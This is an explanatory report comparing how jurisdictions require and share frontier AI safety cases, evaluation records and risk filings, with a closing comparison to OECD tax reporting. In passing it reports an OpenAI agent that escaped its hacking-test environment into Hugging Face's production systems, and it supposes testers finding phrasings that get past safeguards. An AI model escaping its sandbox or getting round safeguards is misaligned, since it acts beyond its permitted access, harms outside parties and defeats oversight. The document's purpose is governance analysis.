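# Reporting frontier AI safety cases and evaluation records across jurisdictions

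## Safety cases, evaluation records and who asks for them

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in use. A handful of companies develop them, usually building a model in one country and offering it in many. Several governments now ask these companies for evidence that their models are safe. The governments mostly ask separately, some under a law and some by informal agreement, and they don't automatically share what they learn. Cross-border reporting covers the documents that a developer gives to each government and anything the governments then pass to one another.

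Here, an authority is any public body that receives or produces safety evidence. Some authorities are regulators with legal powers, and others are government testing institutes without them. Much of the evidence they work with takes the form of evaluation records and safety cases. An evaluation record documents the result of a test on a model, how the testers ran it, and which version of the model they used. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given AI system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. Evaluation records supply much of the evidence in a safety case, but they don't make a safety case on their own because they lack the argument for why the results show that the system is safe enough.

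### How a safety case works

Safety cases come from heavy industry. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Until then, many industries had assured safety by following rules about product design. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened trust in those rules, which gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole. Under a safety case regime, a company has to argue that its system is safe, and a reviewer judges the argument.

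*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes how safety cases could carry over to AI and lists four components. The objective is the level of safety to reach. The paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument explains why the system meets the objective, and the evidence supports the argument. The scope specifies the conditions under which the safety case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. Reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

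*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes how to get from a claim that nobody can test directly, such as "this model does not materially help a novice build a biological weapon", to something testable. The paper's example is hacking, but the same steps work for biology.

The developer begins by splitting the claim into smaller ones, such as one for each stage at which a novice would normally get stuck. This split is already an argument, because it assumes that the list of stages leaves out nothing important, and the developer has to write down and defend that assumption. The developer then replaces the claim that "the model does not help a novice fix failed laboratory work" with a narrower one, that novices with access to the model did no better on a set of troubleshooting tasks than novices with only a search engine. This works only if the tasks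 resemble real laboratory work, which the developer also has to defend. The developer can settle the narrower claim with evidence, in this case an evaluation record that gives the tasks, the number of participants, the scores of both groups and the version of the model.

Goemans and colleagues also want the developer to write down what could defeat the argument. In the biological example, the testers may have done too little elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability), or written tasks may not measure the hands-on skill needed in a laboratory.

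This is an inability argument: the model is safe because it can't do the dangerous thing. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) compares this argument and three others to reasons a robber won't steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant (inability), in jail (control) or someone who doesn't steal (trustworthiness). The fourth argument is deference, in which the head of the security service vouches for the diamond's safety, as a credible AI advisor would for an AI system.

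Goemans and colleagues chose an inability argument because it is the simplest to make, and developers mostly relied on it in 2024. That argument has become hard to sustain for hacking. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent in a hacking test got out of its test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. A safety case for a model like that would have to rest largely on control. Safeguards can differ between countries even when the model's abilities are the same, so a control argument that holds in one country may need to be checked again in another.

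Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although practitioners mostly think they do. Some engineers think they give false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and hard to review. Feakins and colleagues have a narrower complaint about how AI researchers borrowed the idea. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases mostly rely on tests of a finished model. A case written this way can become what engineers call paper safety, a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A foreign authority would struggle to notice this, because it sees the finished document and little of the work behind it.

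### Documents that are easy to confuse with a safety case

Developers write several other documents about safety, and the same test result can turn up in all of them.

| Document | What it covers | Who reads it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | A developer's company-wide policy for assessing and managing severe risks, for all its frontier models | Usually the public |
| Safety case | The argument that one system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions | Management, reviewers, sometimes a regulator |
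| Model report | One model's risks and safeguards, from a signatory of the EU Code of Practice | The EU AI Office |
| System card | A developer's account of one model's abilities, risks and test results at release | The public |
| Evaluation record | One test on one version of a model | Whoever ran the test, and anyone they share it with |

The framework and the safety case differ in more than breadth. Buhl and colleagues point out that even if a developer shows that its model stays under every danger threshold in its framework, the safety case must still explain why those thresholds are the right ones. In the EU, the framework is called the Safety and Security Framework. Signatories of the Code of Practice must describe in it who inside the company is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and assuring systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation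 in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

A system card may contain many of the same results as a model report, but it is public, so the developer has reason to leave out sensitive detail. Evaluation records can come from the developer, an outside tester or a government. Much of the testing still happens inside the companies, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* noted in November 2026. The company that wants to release the model therefore often writes the record too.

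### Power to compel and permission to test

The EU AI Office is the European Commission's regulator for general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

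Despite these powers, the Commission still lacked an overall picture of the incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, according to Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, quoted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the companies had reported incidents to the AI Office as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. In early November the Office therefore sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen thinks part of the problem is that the companies themselves don't always know what their agents are doing. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt whether the EU's AI Act applies to a test that goes wrong before a model is on the market, while a Commission official holds that it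 can if the effects reach the EU market.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models itself before their release, which gives it first-hand results that no filing can supply, but this testing is voluntary. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Anthropic did not provide its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee and added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. In October the US government dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing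 of AI models* (2026). A testing institute may therefore need, in practice, the goodwill of the developer's home government as well as the developer's consent.

### One model, several authorities

Suppose a company in California finishes a model and offers it in the European Union, South Korea and Japan. At home it publishes a safety framework and a system card. It gives the EU AI Office a model report and files another document with the Korean authorities about the service it runs there. Japan's testing institute asks for access, the company agrees, and the institute runs its own tests of how well the safeguards work in Japanese. The company's documents use different templates but repeat much of the same material.

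Suppose the Japanese testers find a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards. The AI Office has a model report in which the company describes those safeguards as adequate, and nothing prompts the office to look again. The Korean authorities don't know that the test took place. The Japanese institute can't tell whether the company has already told the AI Office about the weakness, or whether Europeans are using the version it tested. None of these authorities has a list of what the others hold.

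### What sharing could achieve, and the worries about it

One aim of cross-border reporting is to reduce duplication. A developer could write the common material once, and authorities could stop repeating each other's tests. But an authority that relies on another's check instead of doing its own also accepts any errors in it, and repeating a test independently is one of the better ways to catch such errors.

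Warnings could also reach other governments faster. If an agent breaks out of a test in one country and attacks a company in another, governments elsewhere would want to know before the news is public. But the details that make a warning useful, such as the flaw that the agent exploited, are also useful to attackers. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report safety information to governments and to each other. It argues that a government body receiving these reports needs the capacity to keep sensitive information secure, the expertise to understand it, the resources and legal authority to act on it, and independence. If governments pass reports on, every further recipient would have to meet the same conditions, and a single careless one could leak information that the others had kept secure.

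A third aim is to compare results across models, so that an authority with limited staff can see which model needs attention. Results from different developers can look comparable when they aren't. Martino Lena observes that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces against. Developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose that these were decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

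Some governments cannot test a frontier model at all, so another authority's findings may be their only evidence that doesn't come from the developer. They would then depend on information that they can't check and that may stop arriving. The UK's trouble over Mythos 5.1 suggests that this supply can stop even for a well-equipped institute. Kolt and colleagues would share information only with developers that contribute it, to prevent free-riding. That rule makes sense among companies, but among governments it would exclude those with the least to contribute, who also most need the help.

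### How far practice has got by December 2026

Laws in several jurisdictions, including the EU, South Korea and California, already require developers to file or publish safety documents. Exchange between governments is mostly voluntary. An international network of testing institutes, with members including the EU, Japan, South Korea, the UK and the US, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance gives the institutes a shared account of good testing but does not require them to hand over results.

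The broadest recent pledge is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository for them. On serious incidents they committed to less, recognising only "the value of strengthening existing reporting arrangements" and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the pledge lacks teeth. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed and that enforcement remained unclear. Of the four jurisdictions in the example of the Californian model, only Japan signed.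 South Korea and the EU did not, although Finland, France and the Netherlands signed individually.

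## What developers must file in each jurisdiction

Whether a developer must give a government any documents often depends on how much computing went into training the model. Laws measure this in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. The table covers what a developer provides before any updates or incident reports.

| Jurisdiction | Trigger | Document | Recipient | What is public | Who checks it | Legal force |
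| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | Over 10²⁵ FLOPs, or designation by the Commission | Notification and technical documentation; from Code signatories, also a safety framework and a model report | EU AI Office | A summary of the training data; summaries of the framework and model report where needed | AI Office; outside evaluators under the Code | Binding Act, voluntary Code; fines up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
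| California | Over 10²⁶ FLOPs; full duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency report, summaries of internal-use risk | The public; summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services | Framework and transparency report, with redactions | No routine reviewer; the attorney general can sue | Binding since 1 January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California, plus a list of developers that have filed | No routine reviewer; the attorney general can sue | Binding from 1 January 2027; up to $1 million, then $3 million |
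| Illinois | As in California | As in New York, plus an audit report | The public; the state's emergency management agency and attorney general | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | An independent auditor, every year | Binding; disclosure from 2027, framework and audits from 2028 |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ FLOPs or more | Results of the company's risk management | Ministry of Science and ICT | No duty to publish the results | The ministry | Binding since 22 January 2026; fines up to 30 million won |
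| China | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Security assessment and algorithm filing | Cyberspace Administration of China | A list of services that have filed | The same administration | Binding; the Governance Framework 3.0 is not |
| United Kingdom | The company agrees | None; access to the model | AI Security Institute | What the institute publishes | The institute | Voluntary |
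| Japan | The company agrees | None; access to the model | Japan AI Safety Institute | What the institute publishes | The institute | Voluntary; a 2025 law has no penalties |
| US federal government | The company agrees | None; access before release | Federal government, including its testing centre | No duty to publish | The testing centre | Voluntary |

### The European Union

A company may have to file its first document with the EU before it has released anything. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed, or will pass, 10²⁵ FLOPs. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that the Act's safety duties apply from then on unless the AI Office grants a waiver.

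Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and what the evaluations found. They must keep this documentation ready but submit it only if the AI Office asks. They must also give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes in *Toward a Federal Framework* that these duties are broadly worded and that the Act doesn't explain how to meet them. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice fills that gap by specifying which documents to prepare and what they should contain.

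OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed that chapter. Meta declined, so it has to prove compliance another way. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, in which the company compares its own measures with the Code's. According to Kodama and Chen, the guidelines also warn that a company outside the Code may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

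A signatory gives the AI Office its safety framework and, for each model, a model report. The report is due by the time the model reaches the EU market, although a company acting in good faith can file an interim version and finish the full one within 15 business days. The Code specifies what goes into it:

- a description of the model, including its abilities, how the company trained it, its versions and the behaviour the company intended
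- the reasons for releasing it, including why the remaining risk is acceptable and what safety margin the company left
- the risk assessment, with the evaluations, their results and the safeguards
- any reports by outside evaluators, or an explanation of why there are none

The reasons for release are the part of the report closest to a safety case. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would stop holding, which resemble the possible defeaters that Goemans and colleagues want in a safety case. For each relevant evaluation, the report includes at least five random samples of test inputs and model outputs. Readers can use these to see whether a model scored low because it couldn't do the task or because it refused. But if the model made thousands of attempts, five samples could easily miss a rare success.

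Under the Code, companies should also have independent outsiders test the model. Kodama and Chen report that what evaluators should get includes a version with minimal safeguards where one exists, enough computing power, and a recommended twenty business days before release. A company can skip outside testing if the new model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find qualified evaluators. The rule was contentious even with these exemptions. CSIS recounts that companies thought it went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, argued that companies shouldn't judge their own work.

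The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of the framework and the model report only as far as the public needs them to assess or reduce systemic risk.

If the filed documents leave questions open, the AI Office can request more information under Article 91, and a company risks a fine if it misses the deadline or gives a misleading answer. The Office can also appoint experts under Article 92 to evaluate the model on its behalf, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 allows corrective measures, up to restricting or withdrawing the model.

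The first binding requests, in August 2026, concerned developers' security practices, as Euractiv reported that month in *EU asks AI developers to detail their security practices*. The Code already requires signatories to describe their security measures, so the requests suggest that the AI Office expects to ask for more than the model report contains.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three American states require much the same documents, but companies publish most of them on their own websites instead of sending them to a regulator. California's law came first, and Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). SB 53 replaced a much stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill's approach very light-touch, with transparency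 as the main tool.

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full law. A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models and manages risks from using its models internally. Failing to follow the framework violates the law, so a developer is bound to less if its commitments are few or vague.

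The developer also publishes a transparency report for each new model. Every developer above the computing threshold has to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers also have to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outsiders took part. They can put all this in a system card, so a company that already publishes a thorough one may have little to add. Giving a model to an outside body mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment, so a pre-release test at the UK institute wouldn't trigger a report.

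The developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can do so safely, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The law doesn't require the developer to file the evaluations behind its transparency report, and it doesn't require any agency to review the published documents.

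New York's law is nearly a copy of California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026 and says it brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* treats the frameworks the two states require as identical, whereas Kodama and Chen think New York's must be more detailed.

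California and New York cover the same ten topics, but California requires a company to say how it "approaches" them, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company could publish one framework for both states if it wrote to New York's standard. Whether a framework that satisfies California is detailed enough for New York will depend on how strictly the new office reads "in detail".

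The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires a disclosure statement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current one. The statement lists the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contacts for official questions. The company renews it every two years or when something material changes, and pays a share of the office's costs. The statement gives an authority a reliable list of who is responsible for what, but it does not describe the safety of a model. The office must publish the names of the companies that have filed.

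New York's office can also write rules that require more, without a new statute. The law specifically mentions rules that would make companies send the office the frameworks they now only publish.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, is the first American law to require annual independent compliance audits of large developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The disclosure statement and whistleblower rules start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* defines a safety framework in the same words as California's law, so a company's existing California framework has a good chance of qualifying in Illinois.

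The engrossed bill, an earlier stage of the text titled Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets out how an audit would work:

1. The developer hires an auditor with expertise in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result.
2. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies.
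3. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls.
4. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The Illinois audit checks whether a company met its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, while the outside evaluators under the EU Code test the model itself. A company could pass the Illinois audit by faithfully following a weak framework, and an EU evaluator could find a dangerous ability in a model whose paperwork was perfect. An authority shouldn't treat one kind of report as equivalent to the other.

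Under the engrossed bill, the auditor would see more than the state does, because the agency and the attorney general can request access to the audit report but the developer may redact it. The bill also requires companies to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so that others can verify claims about a model more easily. California and New York have no such rule. The format could also make the same results easier to reuse abroad.

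Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models across the country. That seems right for the published documents, but audits were much harder to agree on. According to CSIS, New York's bill originally required outside assessment, but the requirement was removed. California's bill gained a similar requirement in July 2025 and lost it before passage.

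The state laws might not last in their present form. The Trump administration wants a federal law that overrides them, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A filing system that used California's documents as the part shared across jurisdictions would need to keep working if California stopped requiring them.

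### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. In that version, Article 32 covers systems trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOPs, a threshold set by government decree. The operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. Unlike the American states, Korea requires a company to report to a ministry on how it managed the risks of the system as a whole, including while the system is in public use.

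A foreign company without an office in Korea may also need a domestic representative under Article 36. The decree bases this requirement on revenue and number of users, so a foreign developer with few Korean customers may not need one. The representative submits the Article 32 results to the ministry and is accountable to it, and the law treats the representative's violations as the company's own. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), a small sum for a large developer. The government also announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year.

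China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The administration publishes lists of services that have completed the process.

Under a Chinese technical standard of February 2024, the provider assesses its model by building a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, drawing 1,000 at random, and having people check the answers. At least 90% must be acceptable. Much of the test concerns political and social content, which neither the EU model report nor the American transparency reports are meant to cover. A European authority would therefore learn little from a Chinese filing about whether the model could help build a weapon.

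China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 is guidance and doesn't itself require developers to file anything. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, so overlapping filing requirements matter mainly for Chinese developers that release models abroad and could have to file documents both there and in China.

### Voluntary access in the UK, Japan and the United States

No UK statute requires frontier developers to file safety documents. The UK's AI Security Institute gets access by agreement, an arrangement whose limits became clear over Mythos 5.1. Japan's 2025 AI law calls on companies to cooperate with government policy but sets no penalties, and the Japan AI Safety Institute also depends on companies' consent.

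In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. CSIS reports that the White House then explored requiring companies to prove such models safe before release. The US executive order that followed in June created only a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government early access.

The federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. These cover most of the leading American developers, but a company that has agreed to testing can still decline the next test. On 12 June the same government issued a binding export control directive that blocked access to Mythos and Anthropic's Fable model for people who weren't US citizens. Such an order could prevent a developer from showing a model to a foreign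 institute, even if the developer were willing.

None of these voluntary arrangements requires any document to exist if the company declines. A foreign authority then can't tell whether a test went badly, never took place, or produced unpublished findings.

### Which models the laws cover

The EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs is a tenth of the one in the American states and South Korea. A company that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs and offers it in all these places would have to notify the EU and, if it has signed the Code, submit a model report. It would not have to file anything in California, New York or Illinois under these laws, or in South Korea under Article 32.

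How often this happens is uncertain. CSIS cites May 2026 counts by the research group Epoch AI of about fifteen models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOPs and three trained with more. CSIS concludes that the California law would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which is probably too few. Kodama and Chen count Google and Anthropic among the companies under California's rules. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. The law also counts compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is even harder to estimate.

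The full text of California's SB 53 requires any company whose model passes 10²⁶ FLOPs to publish a basic transparency report, although CSIS describes the law as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue. Only these large developers also need a framework and a risk summary, and only they can receive the law's civil penalty. New York also limits its penalty for these duties to large developers. A small company with a very capable model could therefore break the reporting rules in either state without facing that fine.

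A fixed threshold also misses models that become dangerous with less computing power. The Commission can address this by designating a smaller model. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to change the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. At present they mostly can't, and an authority that receives no filing may not know whether the developer was exempt or failed to file.

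### Which harms the documents cover

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

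The EU definition of systemic risk covers large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Weapons and loss of control are on both the European and American lists, and a developer could use much of the same evidence for both. Manipulation is only on the European list. Hacking is on both, but the scope differs. If an evaluation finds that a model makes human hackers much more effective while a person directs every step, the finding belongs in an EU model report as cyber offence. It probably falls outside the American definition, which for cyberattacks covers conduct without meaningful human oversight.

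The states' definition also requires a "single incident", so a thousand small frauds that together cost $2 billion wouldn't meet it if each were a separate incident. A developer that wrote its common documentation to the American definition would have to add to it for Europe. Starting with the European document would require fewer additions, but the developer would still have to work out which results meet the American numerical thresholds.

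### Models that a company uses only internally

Companies can use a powerful model for their own research long before they sell it. Under the American laws, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer manages catastrophic risk from this internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer then sends the state a quarterly summary.

The company must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes, but the law doesn't require an assessment every quarter. Any requirement to assess regularly has to come from the company's framework, because a company that promises regular assessments must carry them out. In California, the developer can set its own alternative schedule as long as it is reasonable, while in New York the office has to agree to it, which gives the office some say over how often it receives summaries.

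In the EU, a signatory's main filing, the model report, is due when it places the model on the EU market. The Act's recitals exclude some purely internal uses from "placing on the market". The AI Office has some oversight before that point, since the notification duty can arise during training and the Code expects companies to manage risk throughout development. But California could receive a summary about an unreleased model months before the AI Office receives a model report. The Act's focus on the market is also why people disagree about whether it covers a test that goes wrong before release.

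### Evidence or a published summary

A similar set of documents can leave authorities with very different amounts of evidence. CSIS finds that American and international rules share a common core of a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and measures to reduce risk. But the EU AI Office receives detailed results, samples and outside reports, while California receives a public summary and a private one about internal use. The UK institute may receive no file and still know more about how a model behaves, because it has tested the model.

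The penalties differ just as much. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of yearly revenue, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company under pressure to finish several filings before a release has more reason to get the EU filing right.

Published summaries also depend on what the company chose to test. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. The state laws came after that result, but they don't prescribe particular tests. A large developer can meet the publication duty with a short account of a weak evaluation if it followed its framework.

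California, New York and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can therefore act against a dishonest summary, but would need the underlying test results to prove the case. In California, those results usually stay with the company until a whistleblower comes forward or a lawsuit forces the company to disclose them.

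## Common and national files in tax and medicines

Tax authorities once had a similar problem. By the early 2010s, many countries had written their own rules about what multinational companies must document. According to the OECD's final report on Action 13 (2015), compliance costs had risen sharply, yet authorities often found the documents uninformative. Medicine regulators also had differing requirements, so companies had to rearrange the same trial results for each country. Both fields now separate the information common to all countries from the information specific to one.

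### Three tax documents

Companies in the same multinational group often sell to each other at prices the group sets, called transfer prices. If a subsidiary in a high-tax country pays a sister company in a low-tax country a large fee to use a brand, profit moves to the low-tax country. Under the arm's length principle, transfer prices should match what unrelated companies would have agreed.

In 2013 the OECD and the G20 adopted a fifteen-point plan against base erosion and profit shifting, which means moving profits away from where a company does business. The plan's Action 13 divides documentation into a master file, a local file and a country-by-country report.

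The company writes the master file once for the whole group. It contains an organisation chart and the group's consolidated accounts and tax rulings. It also describes the main businesses and their supply chains, the group's financing, and who owns the important patents and brands. It is an overview, so the company doesn't need to list every patent. A group may organise the file by line of business, but every country still gets the whole file.

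The local file covers one country and describes the significant transactions between the local subsidiary and the rest of the group, with amounts, contracts and an analysis of why the prices are fair. Each country decides which transactions are large enough to include and which languages it accepts. The local file can refer to the master file instead of repeating it. The company sends both files directly to the tax authority in each country that requires them.

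The country-by-country report is mostly a table with one row per country, showing revenue, profit before tax, tax paid, tax accrued, capital, accumulated earnings, employees and tangible assets. The company also lists every entity in the group and what it does. It normally files the report only with the tax authority of the parent company's home country, which passes it on to the other countries' authorities. Authorities use the report to decide which companies to examine more closely, and they use the other two files to help start an audit.

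### How one report travels

Suppose a German group has subsidiaries in Brazil and Kenya, and its financial year is the calendar year. Under the OECD's model rules, its report for 2025 would travel like this:

1. The group checks its total revenue for 2024. If it was at least €750 million, the group must report on 2025.
2. By 31 December 2025, each subsidiary tells its own tax authority which company in the group will file the report, and where.
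3. By 31 December 2026, twelve months after the financial year ends, the parent files the report in Germany.
4. By 31 March 2027, the German authority sends it to Brazil and Kenya. The limit is 15 months after the year ends, or 18 months for the first year that a country exchanges reports.

The threshold excludes about 85 to 90% of multinational groups, but the OECD estimated that the remaining groups control about 90% of corporate revenue. The notice in step 2 matters because it lets the Kenyan authority know that a report exists and who should send it. AI authorities mostly can't know this about each other's files. But the process is slow, and some of the activity in the report is more than two years old by the time Kenya receives it.

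If the German report doesn't arrive, Kenya can sometimes require the local subsidiary to file it instead. The OECD's model law allows this in three situations: Germany doesn't require the parent to file, the two countries have a tax treaty but no working agreement to exchange these reports, or Germany has persistently failed to send them. The group can avoid local filing by choosing another of its companies to file in a country that exchanges these reports with Kenya.

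The fallback has a gap. If Germany required the report but had no tax agreement of any kind with Kenya, none of the three situations would apply. Kenya would receive no report and, under the model law, couldn't demand one locally. Countries with few treaties are the most likely to be affected.

A country must also meet three conditions to receive reports:

- **Confidentiality.** Its law must protect the reports at least as well as it protects information received under a tax treaty. Before exchange begins, the authority answers a detailed questionnaire about matters such as staff background checks, building security and how it ends departing employees' access.
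- **Consistency.** It must use the standard template without adding or removing anything. Several emerging economies, including Brazil, China and India, wanted the report to include interest, royalties and service fees paid within the group. They said they needed these figures to assess risk and struggled to get information about groups based elsewhere.
- **Appropriate use.** It may use the report to assess risk, compile statistics or decide what to ask in an audit. It may not raise a company's tax bill on the basis of the report alone, and if it does, it must give way when the other country objects.

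The limit on use probably made it easier for governments to agree to share the figures, because a receiving authority has to investigate before it can act on them. The recipient can report suspected errors to the home authority, which must use its domestic powers to correct them. If a recipient seriously breaks the confidentiality or use rules, the sender can consult the recipient and then suspend the exchange.

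By September 2025, more than 120 jurisdictions had rules for filing country-by-country reports, and 101 of them had agreements to exchange the reports, according to EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* (2025). The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) counts more than 4,900 bilateral exchange relationships. Every year, the OECD reviews each country's laws, exchange arrangements and use of the reports. The latest review covered 142 jurisdictions, according to an October article by the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026).

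### Profit counted twice

Despite this system, the filings contained faulty numbers for years. The original instructions told companies to leave dividends from other group companies out of revenue but didn't say whether to leave them out of profit, so some companies included them in profit and others didn't.

Suppose the Brazilian subsidiary earns €100 million, pays €30 million in tax and sends the remaining €70 million to its German parent as a dividend. If the parent counts the dividend as profit, the report shows €170 million of profit although the group earned only €100 million. The tax rate appears to be about 18% instead of 30%. If the dividend passes through a Dutch holding company that also counts it as profit, the apparent rate falls to 12.5%.

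How much this distorts the real figures depends on the company. In *The long way to tax transparency*, Godar, Aliprandi and colleagues (2023) compared the voluntarily published reports of 35 multinationals with their annual accounts. The problem was minor on average, but correcting it could make a substantial difference for individual companies. This matters to an authority that uses the reports to pick companies for audit. Several governments have studied the effect on their own data, and the Netherlands' *Dividends and other mismatches in the Dutch CbCRs* covers every year from 2016 to 2022.

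The fault also affects some of the best-known findings from these reports. The OECD's *Corporate Tax Statistics* for the 2022 financial year show that multinationals report 18% of their profits but only 4% of their employees in investment hubs (places where foreign investment is very large compared with the economy), which suggests profit shifting. But the main business of group companies in these hubs is holding shares, so dividends probably inflate profits most there. Revenue per employee is a safer comparison because revenue excludes these dividends. Its median is $1,729,000 in the hubs and $335,000 elsewhere, so the suspicion of profit shifting doesn't rest on the dividend error alone.

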